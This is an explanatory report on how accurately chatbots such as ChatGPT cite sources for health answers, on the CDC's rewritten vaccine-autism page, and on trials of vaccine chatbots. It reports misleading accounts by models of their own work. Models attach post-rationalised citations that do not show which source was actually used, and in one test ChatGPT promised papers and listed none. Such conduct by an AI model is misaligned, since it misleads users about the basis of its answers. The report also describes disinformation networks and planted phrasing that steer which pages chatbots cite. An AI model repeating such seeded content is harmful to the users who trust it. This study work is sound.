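Checking every sentence against its source by hand would take far too long, so researchers have automated it. SourceCheckup, an early attempt from Stanford University, generates medical questions like those people post in online forums, gets an answer with sources from a chatbot, splits the answer into single statements, and has a language model check each statement against the sources. An early run, described by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The checking model's verdicts matched the doctors' consensus more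 often than the doctors agreed with one another.

Wu and colleagues published the full study in 2025, and other researchers quote two different results from it. Jacques and colleagues report that 50% to 90% of the answers lacked full support from their sources, depending on the model. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, report that 30% to 50% of individual statements may have lacked adequate support.

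Both can be true, because one unsupported statement is enough to keep an answer from being fully supported. If an answer makes five statements and each has an independent 30% chance of lacking support, the chance that all five are supported is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so about 83% of such answers would contain at least one unsupported statement. In practice, unsupported statements tend to cluster in the same answers, which lowers that figure. Someone who reads that "up to 90%" of answers lack full support could easily imagine answers much worse than one with a single unsupported statement.

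In the test by Vykopal and colleagues, the linked pages supported roughly 85% of ChatGPT's statements, which looks far better than the SourceCheckup results. The newer models may well cite more accurately, but the later test also differs in ways that favour them. Vykopal and colleagues took their claims from published fact-checks, so the web already had a page about almost exactly each claim, and about 89% of the ChatGPT conversations cited a fact-checking site. Few people who ask how much creatine to take will get a page that answers precisely their question. When a passage had no link of its own, Vykopal and colleagues also compared it with every page that ChatGPT had cited in the conversation, which made it more likely that at least one page would support it.

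Even at 85%, an answer with 15 factual statements would have about two with no support in the linked pages. Here too, a language model made the judgements, and that study did not check them against human readers.

A test of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave a much lower figure. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench to Google (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. That advice is old and familiar, so it may well have come from the model's training data.

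The 56.7% includes a correction because the checking program was too strict. The researchers checked 100 statements by hand and disagreed with the program on 19, and in 16 of those they thought the page did support the statement. That sample is small, and HealthBench questions are longer and more complicated than most searches. The figure is also for Google, so it cannot be used to judge whether ChatGPT's links are better or worse. It does show that a large company's recently tested product can attach many links to sentences they do not support when answering ordinary medical questions.

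Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews using criteria that doctors had written for HealthBench, and found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. A model may give the right answer but link to a page that does not support it, or it may accurately repeat an unreliable page. When a cited page supports a claim, readers can judge the claim by its source, but the claim may still be false.

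Some of the failures come from poorly chosen links. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations from reference material they had read. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached quotations that fully established only 37.1% of its claims. Another model then searched the sections Claude had read and found enough evidence to raise the share to 85.1%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share after this search was above 92.5%. So if a linked page does not contain a claim, the model may have read it on another page rather than made it up.

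The models in that test worked from supplied references, which should be easier than working from web search results. The test still suggests that OpenAI could improve ChatGPT's citations a good deal, without improving its knowledge, by making it attach the passage it relied on.

### Whether the page shaped the answer

A page that gives the 97% figure may still not be where the model got it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term post-rationalisation for a model that answers from memory and then looks for a page to cite. They call a citation faithful only if the page was among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the danger as "a misleading facade of credibility".

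Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it questions with five passages from Wikipedia and collected its cited answers. They then copied a few words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited and asked again. If the model moved its citation to the altered passage, it was presumably matching words rather than citing the passage it had drawn the answer from. This happened in 12% of cases when the altered passage was random and in 57% when it was on the right subject.

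Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and three versions of it that developers had trained further to search. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

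They also added a control that Wallat and colleagues had left out, running the test without the planted words. This control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for some other sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited all of those passages, because the researchers had picked them for having been cited. With the planted words, it cited 79% to 90% of them, which would look like very frequent post-rationalisation without the control.

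The control rate was zero for passages the model had not cited, so the planted words accounted for the whole effect. The citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one in seven, though pooling the three sets gives about one in eight. The versions trained to search did no better than the original, presumably because their training rewarded correct answers regardless of citations.

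The large difference between 57% and about 13% probably comes from the models as well as from the stricter counting. Neither figure is an estimate for ChatGPT, which is far larger and which OpenAI may have trained to cite differently. The test also has a limit that both papers could have stressed more. When the citation moves to the cartoon, this shows that the citation is a bad record of where the answer came from, but not that the answer came from memory. The model could have read the article about Ledger, used it, and then put the wrong number at the end of the sentence.

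Outsiders can test ChatGPT's dependence on search more crudely by switching search off. Suzgun and colleagues did this in February 2026 with multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News. The chatbots in this part of the test got 89% to 97% right with search and 51% to 61% without it, where guessing would give 20%. So the pages they found clearly shaped many of the answers. Over 70% of the errors occurred because a chatbot had fetched the wrong page or no relevant one.

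The same method would work for a vaccine schedule that changed last month. It could not show whether the CDC page shaped the answer with the 97% figure, because ChatGPT would give that number with or without a search. The method also measures the effect of search as a whole, over many questions, so it cannot show which page a particular sentence came from.

OpenAI's search records would help, but the public part seems incomplete. Strauss and colleagues found that the logs for GPT-4o listed almost exactly the pages that its answers cited, with a median of two for both, while Perplexity's models listed ten pages and cited five. They think OpenAI removes pages from the logs that the model read but did not cite. Also, 7% of GPT-4o's links led to pages missing from its log. Either the log leaves out some visits or the model wrote those addresses from memory, in which case even a working link does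 not prove that the system fetched the page.

They want every company to publish a standard record of which pages its system retrieved, how it ranked them and which it cited. Their main concern is payment for publishers, whose work chatbots read without credit, but the record would also help people understand why a chatbot gave a particular answer about statins or seaweed. It would not show which pages influenced the answer, because a listed page might have had no effect on the wording.

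### Pages made to be cited

A link in a ChatGPT answer is valuable to the page's owner, and companies have begun to compete for it. Consultants who used to help clients rise in Google's rankings now offer to make chatbots more likely to pick a client's page, a service called "answer engine optimisation" or "generative engine optimisation". One common method is schema markup, which adds labels to a page's code that identify its subject and author for machines. Others are adding a recent date, lengthening the text and including a notice of medical review.

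Jacques and colleagues looked for these features in the pages that ChatGPT had cited. They found schema markup on 87% of the commercial pages, 78% of the private practices' pages and 43% of the journal articles. The practices' pages were also the most up to date, with 62% dated from 2024 to 2026. Many belonged to single dental or eye clinics little known outside their towns, which shows that a small business can get into ChatGPT's answers.

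The study does not show that the optimisation worked, because the researchers examined only the pages that ChatGPT cited and could not say whether uncited pages had fewer of these features. Most modern website software adds schema markup automatically. Some of the features are also good practice in their own right, such as updating a clinic's advice every year.

The motive is clear, though, and many sellers in health would profit. Larger sites already benefit from the change from links to summaries. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results for the same question. The overviews drew more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on universities and government bodies.

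The clearest example of claims deliberately planted for chatbots to repeat comes from politics. Vykopal and colleagues counted about 130 citations of disinformation sources in the four chatbots' answers on the war in Ukraine, about three-quarters of them to outlets linked to Russian propaganda. They cite earlier work which found that such networks publish in bulk so that AI systems will pick up their claims. The health answers in their test had much better sources, with about 1% of ChatGPT's links going to low-credibility sites. But the test used claims that fact-checkers had already examined, so the result may not hold for a new supplement that no one has fact-checked.

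Planting can work without false statements. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, four words that echoed the model's answer were sometimes enough to attract the citation. If ChatGPT is vulnerable in the same way, a shop could copy sound advice about vitamin B12 in the phrasing that chatbots tend to use, and get a link to a page that sells tablets next to a correct sentence. Finding out how often this happens would require seeing the pages that ChatGPT read but did not cite, which OpenAI's logs appear to leave out.

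## When the official source itself changes

An official page can change after ChatGPT has learned from it or linked to it. The CDC's page on vaccines and autism has the same web address as in 2024, but since 19 November 2025 the agency has used it to dispute its earlier statements there. Most researchers grade ChatGPT's answers against official guidance, and about a fifth of the links in one test led to government pages. If the guidance moves away from the evidence, both the grades and the links become less reliable signs of accuracy.

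### The rewritten page on autism

Before the change, the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* began with the finding that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". The agency supported this with reviews by the Institute of Medicine (now the National Academy of Medicine) and with its own research. In the new version, the agency calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has "not ruled out" a role for infant vaccines.

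| Subject | Old page (December 2024) | New page |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines in general | Studies show no link with autism | Studies have not ruled out a link with infant vaccines |
| Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine | Does not increase the risk of autism | Reviews found no association, but the studies have serious flaws |
| Ingredients | No link with any ingredient | Aluminium needs further investigation |
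| Heading | Vaccines do not cause autism | The same heading, with an asterisk |

The asterisk leads to a note at the bottom, where the CDC says it kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, then Bill Cassidy, a Republican doctor. According to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, Kennedy had promised Cassidy at his confirmation hearing not to remove such statements from the site.

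The health department cited the Data Quality Act as its legal reason for the change. The act requires federal agencies to ensure that the information they publish is objective and sound. The CDC now says that its old statement broke this law, and that it and other agencies had spread the statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy. A department spokesman said the update would "reflect gold standard, evidence-based science", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements*. Kennedy told The New York Times that he had ordered the change personally, according to POZ, a magazine about HIV. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer that August, told CIDRAP News that the agency's scientists took no part in the change.

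### How good the new argument is

The new page is strongest where it separates MMR from the vaccines babies get in their first six months. Researchers have studied MMR and autism many times but have done much less direct work on the others. The CDC fairly reports that four reviews, published between 1991 and 2021, found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

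The old page relied on less direct evidence for the infant vaccines. It cited nine studies, funded or carried out by the CDC, that found no link between autism and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. It also cited a 2013 study of antigens, the substances in vaccines that prompt the body to make antibodies. That study found that children with and without autism had received the same total amount of antigen in their first two years. This is good evidence against the idea that too many vaccines overload the immune system, but the study didn't directly compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. An editor could have narrowed the old wording to reflect this.

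The CDC instead treated the lack of direct studies as a reason for suspicion. It notes that autism diagnoses have risen along with the number of infant vaccines. Many other things have risen since the 1980s, and researchers told the Los Angeles Times that a broader definition of autism and improved diagnosis explain the trend better. The CDC also cites a study in which parents of babies vaccinated against hepatitis B in their first month were three times as likely to report autism. The government review that examined this study judged it insufficient evidence of an association.

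The CDC describes a large Danish study of aluminium, which manufacturers add to some vaccines to strengthen the immune response. The study found no increased risk of developmental disorders. The CDC then picks out one result from the supplementary material, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. Large studies report many such subgroup results. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons where no real effect exists, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A single raised figure is a reason to check it in another population, but it is weak evidence against the study's overall result.

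The larger problem is the standard of proof. A large enough study can show that any effect must be very small, but no study can show that it is exactly zero. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, told CNN that science cannot prove one thing does not cause another. By the standard of "not ruled out", the CDC could never say that a vaccine does not cause a particular condition.

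Scientists mostly replied by pointing to the amount of evidence. CIDRAP News counts 40 high-quality studies since 1998, with 5.6 million people in seven countries. Eric Fombonne, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Oregon Health & Science University, objected that the page cites fringe studies with poor methods and misrepresents good ones (The Transmitter, *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*, 2025). The department promised to update the page with results from its own assessment of the causes of autism. Nine months later, that research had produced no evidence of a link with vaccines (Seitz and Armour, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, 2026).

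### Two schedules for the same child

The disagreement soon spread from one page to the childhood vaccine schedule. In January 2026 the CDC cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases it recommended vaccinating every child against. For some of the others, including flu, hepatitis B and rotavirus, it left parents and doctors to decide case by case. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the professional body for US children's doctors, published its own schedule, which kept those vaccines routine. In March a federal judge put the CDC's cuts on hold.

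President Trump then signed an order on childhood vaccines in August and publicly blamed the vaccines for the rise in autism. His administration began working out how to apply the order. Kennedy was still making false or misleading claims about autism and vaccination that month, according to *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026).

Many paediatricians feel they can no longer send families to the CDC for trustworthy information, and some have written their own guidance (Brown, 2026, *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*). Maureen Durkin, a professor of population health at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told The Transmitter that health insurers increasingly follow the recommendations of bodies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP). Kennedy has accused the AAP of bias because it accepts money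 from vaccine makers.

A question such as "Does my six-year-old need a flu shot?" can therefore have two official-sounding answers in the same country. When CHOP's staff tested ChatGPT in 2024, they marked it wrong for listing the flu vaccine as optional. The same reply would be roughly right under the CDC's January 2026 schedule but still wrong under the AAP's.

### What ChatGPT answered afterwards

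No published study seems to have asked the same chatbot about autism and vaccines just before and just after the CDC's change. The closest evidence is a loose comparison between tests years apart. In October 2023, GPT-3.5 correctly traced the autism scare to Andrew Wakefield's discredited study. In October 2026, with more than 1,000 measles cases in Pennsylvania that year, the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics (CHIBE) asked ChatGPT about the measles vaccine. According to Ross, ChatGPT answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism.

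In the same test, ChatGPT correctly gave the CDC's advice on doses, the first at 12–15 months and the second at four to six years. It was also right not to adopt the doubt in the agency's new text about autism.

There are two likely reasons. When ChatGPT answers from memory, one rewritten page has little influence compared with the thousands of pages where hospitals, charities and newspapers have said for decades that vaccines do not cause autism. When the page changed, ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.1 or an older model, and even GPT-5.2, released in December, was trained on data from before the change. Models trained on more recent text have learned from the new page, but also from many articles that quote its wording to refute it. When ChatGPT searches the web, it may find some of these articles along with the CDC page.

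However, the test used a question about MMR, which is the easier case. The CDC still acknowledges that reviews found no association between MMR and autism, with a high strength of evidence. Its new doubts are mainly about vaccines given to younger babies. Asking whether the hepatitis B vaccine causes autism would be a harder test, since a model would find fewer direct studies and a prominent government page suggesting that it might.

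CHIBE's staff also tried to get ChatGPT to help them refuse the vaccine. They asked what they could tell a doctor to support their decision, and ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence on each worry. It found a practice in Philadelphia that accepts unvaccinated children, but added that a practice that accepts them may not be willing to sign an exemption. When they asked for key papers on the health risks of MMR, it said it would separate papers that document real side effects from those contradicted by later research, but then listed none. The vaccine does have rare side effects, such as seizures brought on by fever, so a parent with an honest question would not have got the papers that could answer it.

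Ross calls the test informal, and it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would give a worse answer. But it shows that a change on the CDC's website had not automatically changed ChatGPT's answer eleven months later. The effect on ChatGPT's answers could grow if state health departments and clinics copy the new wording. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist at the University of Saskatchewan, predicted in POZ that the page "will be cited as evidence" in efforts to drop most childhood vaccines. A chatbot that cites it would help those efforts, whether or not anyone intended it to.

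### America.gov, a chatbot limited to official sources

The White House launched the America.gov chatbot on 29 September 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, draws on about 29,000 government websites and links to the pages behind each answer (Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). This partly solves the problem of untraceable sources, since readers know where every answer is supposed to come from.

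Céline Gounder, an infectious disease doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked the tool 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects within a day of its launch. Gounder found that it got some right and some wrong. Mixed results would be expected, because the government pages it draws on include both careful older guidance and the rewritten page on autism.

Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that America.gov contradicted President Trump's August claim that the country was requiring "72 jabs" for children. The chatbot replied that the United States did not require 72 shots and that the CDC gives guidance to clinicians. It added that CDC materials had described protecting children against 14 diseases before the age of two, with combination vaccines keeping the number of injections lower than that. The figure of 14 fits the schedule from before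 2026 better than the shortened one, so the chatbot was probably drawing on older CDC text. That text helped it correct Trump, but it could have misled a parent who wanted the current schedule.

The answers also changed quickly. On the first morning, America.gov stated that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025. That afternoon it refused to answer the question, and by the evening it was answering such questions again. It also stopped answering a question about fraud in the 2020 election, though it continued to contradict Trump about inflation. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) quotes the White House promising further updates, and reports that it was unclear whether officials had changed the settings to protect the president.

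Legum's and The Straits Times' examples are about politics and prices, but the same thing could happen to an answer about vaccines. The government controls the pages the chatbot reads and can also decide which questions the chatbot refuses. According to the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, initial analyses found that the chatbot's answers generally followed government records even where those contradicted the administration. This good result depends on agencies continuing to publish such records.

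### The nutrition site that sent people to Grok

The administration took nearly the opposite approach with realfood.gov, its website for the new dietary guidelines. In February 2026 the site invited visitors to use Grok "to get real answers about real food" and linked to Grok's ordinary public website. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* reports that the site removed Grok's name after the outlet's journalists asked about it, but kept the link. Visitors could ask only a few questions before Grok prompted them to sign up.

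A White House official said AI can help people apply the guidelines to their own lives. But the departments involved did not answer when Nextgov/FCW asked what would ensure that the tool's answers were accurate. The official described the tool as the publicly available version of Grok, which can draw on much more than the guidelines, and its answers may differ from them.

Protein is a likely point of disagreement. The new guidelines advise adults to eat 1.2 to 1.6 grams per kilogram of body weight a day, while the long-standing US recommended allowance is 0.8 grams. For a 70 kg person, that is 84–112 grams a day instead of 56. The older figure appears in decades of textbooks, leaflets and articles. The two figures also have different purposes, since the allowance is meant to prevent deficiency in nearly all healthy people. A chatbot could reasonably give either, and a visitor who arrived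 from the government's website might assume the answer was the government's.

Nextgov/FCW also asked Grok why it was on the site. Grok replied that a shared hostility to mainstream views had probably played a big role, and that recommending it on a government site helped a company friendly to the administration. Grok had no record of the decision, so its explanation was a guess, but the reply shows how little control the government had over what the chatbot it recommended told people.

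### Follow the authorities or weigh the studies

Some chatbots, such as America.gov, are designed to follow authorities that the developer has named as trusted. Ordinary chatbots come closer to weighing whatever they have learned or found. ChatGPT does some of both, since its training favours well-known institutions but doesn't require it to follow any of them.

Answers that follow health authorities are easy to check, and this approach suits questions that only an authority can settle. Germany and the United States, for example, set different ages for the second measles dose. Trials cannot show that one age is correct, because each country chose the age that fits its own programme. If a chatbot worked out its own schedule from the literature, the result might be medically sensible but not accepted by any school or insurer.

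The weakness of this design is that every answer can change without warning to the user when the authority changes its position. People also keep trusting the authority's name for a while after its content has worsened. According to KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026), recent research suggests that attributing false claims to authoritative sources can make people more willing to share them. KFF had earlier warned that the CDC's new wording would reach a public that was already unsure. In KFF's April 2025 poll, 63% of adults had heard the claim that MMR has been proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5% thought it was definitely true, but most were not certain either way (KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025)).

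A developer could replace the CDC with the AAP on its list of authorities, but such a list accepts or rejects a whole site at a time, which leaves no room for partial trust. Durkin told The Transmitter that most of the CDC's other information on autism was still accurate and helpful. Anders Hviid, a Danish epidemiologist, advised more scepticism of the agency but noted that good people still work there.

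Weighing the studies protects against a single captured agency, and it is the better approach to a question such as whether a vaccine causes autism, where the answer does not depend on who is in office. But it can fail in less visible ways, and the reader cannot see how the model weighed the evidence. A model tends to learn claims that people repeat often, and on supplements those may come from advertisements. It may also give a poor study the same weight as a good one. Fombonne complained that the CDC's page cherry-picked studies to fit what its writers already believed, and a model could do the same in seconds if a user asked it for evidence of harm.

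The best compromise is probably to treat questions about cause and effect differently from questions about schedules. For a claim about cause and effect, a chatbot should describe the evidence and mention any agency that disagrees with it. For a schedule, it should name the authority, the country and the date, and give both versions when two credible bodies differ. A parent who asks about hepatitis B would then learn that the CDC and the AAP disagree, which many parents would want to know before an appointment. This would make answers longer and less decisive, and many people already find ChatGPT's answers on vaccines hard to read.

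### Marking answers when the standard moves

Studies mark ChatGPT's answers right or wrong against a reference standard, which is either published guidance or expert judgement. Deiana and colleagues took their myths and corrections from the WHO, and the Singapore team checked GPT-3.5 against the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. Neither choice seemed controversial at the time. Kennedy dismissed all the committee's members in June 2025 and appointed new ones, so a team that repeated the Singapore test today with the same method would be checking answers against the judgement of different people.

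Automated tests are more vulnerable to such a change, because nobody may notice it. If someone built a new version of VaxEval from the CDC's current pages and no expert checked the items, the autism item could count "studies have not ruled it out" as correct and "vaccines do not cause autism" as an error. ChatGPT would then lose a point for repeating the correct answer it gave at Penn.

Suppose the CDC and the AAP disagree on ten of the 100 questions in a test. Two chatbots each answer 81 of the other 90 correctly, but one follows the AAP on the disputed ten and the other follows the CDC.

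| Marked against | Chatbot that follows the AAP | Chatbot that follows the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| AAP schedule | 91% | 81% |
| CDC schedule | 81% | 91% |

Either table row on its own would look like a clear win for one chatbot. The whole difference comes from the choice of standard.

Scientific consensus is a more reliable standard for factual claims. Tiller's group marked chatbots down for departing from it and for false balance, according to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers*. By those criteria, the CDC's new page would be a problematic answer. But consensus is harder to write down than a schedule, and someone has to decide whose views count. A sceptic could say that researchers were happy to use the CDC until it disagreed with them. Researchers can reply that the studies came first and the CDC's authority depended on reporting them accurately, but this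 is convincing only if they cite the studies when they mark an answer, rather than switching to another agency.

Checks on ChatGPT's links have the same problem. A program that judges whether a linked page supports a sentence could accept "vaccines do not cause autism" because of the heading on the CDC's page, and also accept a sentence doubting that claim because of the text under the heading. A program that rates whole websites would rate the link credible in both cases.

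Researchers can avoid much of this by saving a dated copy of the guidance they grade answers against, and by reporting results separately for questions on which credible bodies disagree. Older versions are sometimes still available. Pharmacy Times' *CDC's Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging* cites the earlier autism page from Restored CDC, an independent website that hosts copies of the agency's older pages. Anyone regrading the answers in a 2023 study will need such a copy, because the link in the study may now lead to different advice.

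## What happens when patients and clinicians use the answers

Grading ChatGPT's answers for accuracy does not show how they affect people's health, because a parent can misread an accurate answer or ignore a wrong one. Some researchers have therefore watched people use chatbots and recorded what they decided. The strongest of these studies are about vaccination and urgent symptoms.

### A chatbot against a leaflet

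In March and April 2025, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada for *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*. Each had a child aged 11 to 17 who, as far as the parent knew, had not had the HPV vaccine. The parents first rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year, and the average was 27.

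About a week later, the team randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group got no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading HPV vaccination pages, about 600 words long, from their own country's health authority. The other two groups chatted with GPT-4o for at least three minutes, either in its usual style or in a conversational style with no more than three sentences per message. The team had instructed the chatbot to encourage vaccination and had told it each parent's main reason for hesitating, so it promoted vaccination more than ChatGPT normally does.

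All the parents then rated their intention again. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference from the group that got no message divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the parents' scores after allowing for their first rating).

| Group | Parents | Effect straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official pages | 325 | 0.53 | Still higher | 0.17 |
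| Chatbot, usual style | 324 | 0.48 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chatbot, short messages | 324 | 0.33 | Still higher | No clear effect |
| No message | 324 | | | |

The parents' changes in intention had a standard deviation of 25 points, so an effect of 0.53 standard deviations is roughly 13 points on the 100-point scale. By day 45, only the official pages still had an effect, and it had shrunk to about a third of its original size.

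A web page did at least as well as a chatbot that knew each parent's main worry, which is a little surprising. The amount of text may be one reason. The chatbot in its usual style wrote an average of 821 words, while the parents typed only 63 in either version, so they spent most of the conversation reading. The official pages were shorter, and their writers had already picked the most important points.

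More parents also dropped out of the two chatbot groups, where 72 opened the session but left before rating their intention, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, which is reasonable, but parents who give up on a chatbot probably differ from those who finish.

The trial required every parent in the reading group to stay on the official pages for three minutes. In TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, Sehgal asks whether hesitant parents would do that at home, and points out that chatbots are more interactive. Readers also have to trust the authority that publishes the pages. TechTarget cites a survey in which the share of US adults who trust the CDC's advice fell from 75% to about 50% between 2022 and 2025. The trial took place before the CDC rewrote its page on autism,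 so a similar trial today might give a different result for American parents.

No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who got no message. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 82 children in the trial had been vaccinated by day 45, or about 20 per group. The trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if a chatbot roughly doubled the vaccination rate.

Other trials found that chatbots did better than written material. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intentions more than a CDC brochure did. But as Sehgal and colleagues point out, parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and the researchers asked about their intentions in the same session. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes an experiment in which a chatbot that answered people's own concerns did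 better than one that repeated standard messages, especially among the most hesitant. That experiment also measured only willingness and intentions.

### Trials that counted vaccinations

People often intend to get a vaccine and never do, so trials that count vaccinations are more useful than trials that measure intentions. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest trial of a large language model that counted vaccinations. Heidi Larson and Leesa Lin, who co-wrote it, had already argued in the *BMJ* that AI could help with vaccine hesitancy.

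The team randomly assigned 180 Chinese middle school classes so that parents in the same class would be in the same group. Parents of girls in half the classes could use a vaccine chatbot for two weeks, while the rest got the existing local HPV promotion. The analysis covered 2,671 parents. Most Chinese families have to pay for the HPV vaccine themselves.

Among parents offered the chatbot, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment within the two weeks, compared with 1.8% of parents not offered it. Most of these were bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group (1.3%) and one in the other group (0.1%) had received the vaccine. If every booking led to an injection, the chatbot would have produced one extra vaccination for about every 19 parents offered it. Counting only the girls already vaccinated, it produced one for about every 80.

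The chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. Willingness fell by three or four points in both groups, with no significant difference between them. About 70% of the parents were willing all along, so the chatbot probably helped some of them to act, perhaps by answering practical questions about cost and eligibility or by reminding them. Parents who had the chatbot were more likely to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49.1% against 17.6%).

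This could explain much of the difference from the Pennsylvania trial, where the parents were mostly unwilling to begin with. The comparison group in China also got nothing new to read, and a good leaflet might have helped those families too.

Zixin Wang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong has led two studies that checked vaccination receipts, which are better evidence than parents' or patients' own reports. In *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) gave 45 people aged 65 or over a flu-vaccine chatbot for a month. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and retrieved relevant entries from questions and answers that experts had prepared before it replied. Within three months, 15 of the 45 (33%) got a flu shot, compared with 8 of 55 similar people (15%) from a different study.

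The researchers did not assign people at random. The chatbot users had agreed to join a study of a flu-vaccine chatbot, so they may already have been more interested in the vaccine. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.72, with a plausible range of 1.01 to 7.35, so the true effect could be close to nothing or very large.

The other study, *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial with 374 older people. Of those given the full chatbot, 29.4% were vaccinated, compared with 18.7% of those whose chatbot only sent a standard video. This is the firmest result among these studies, but the chatbot was not a large language model. It asked people whether they planned to get vaccinated, chose a video to suit their intentions, and answered questions by matching keywords to a prepared list. It gave people who were ready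 the addresses and opening hours of nearby hospitals.

A still simpler tool, a chatbot with reminders about the next Covid-19 dose, increased vaccination in Argentina by 1.56 percentage points over no message, according to *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina*. It also did better than a one-way reminder. The chatbot more than tripled the vaccination rate compared with no message, so fewer than 0.8% of the people who got no message must have been vaccinated.

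The evidence that chatbots increase vaccination is strongest for those that help people book appointments or send them reminders, which may not require a large language model. It is weak evidence about what happens when someone asks ChatGPT on their own whether a vaccine is safe, because every chatbot in these trials had a single purpose and its designers had decided in advance what it should recommend.

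### From one injection to a daily habit

A vaccination takes one or a few appointments, but a change in diet or exercise has to last for years. A nudge that fades within 45 days can still be useful if the parent has booked the vaccination by then, but it would be much less useful to someone trying to give up smoking.

Research on cancer screening suggests that the effort involved matters as well. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), Sehgal and others found that a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test at home but did not change their intentions about a colonoscopy, which requires a day of preparation and a hospital visit. If the same is true of lifestyle advice, ChatGPT might more easily persuade people to buy a different breakfast cereal than to exercise four times a week.

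Some people act on lifestyle advice from ChatGPT, for better or worse. The Colorado teacher who tracks his potassium credits it with helping to lower his blood pressure, while the man in Seattle took bromide for three months after consulting it. Individual cases are not enough to tell which outcome is more common. Finding out would take a trial that follows people for months and measures their weight, blood pressure or smoking directly, because people are bad at remembering what they ate.

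### People with a chatbot, and the chatbot alone

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford tested what happens when people ask a chatbot about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

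The team then asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine they were in one of the scenarios at home. They had to choose how to respond and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

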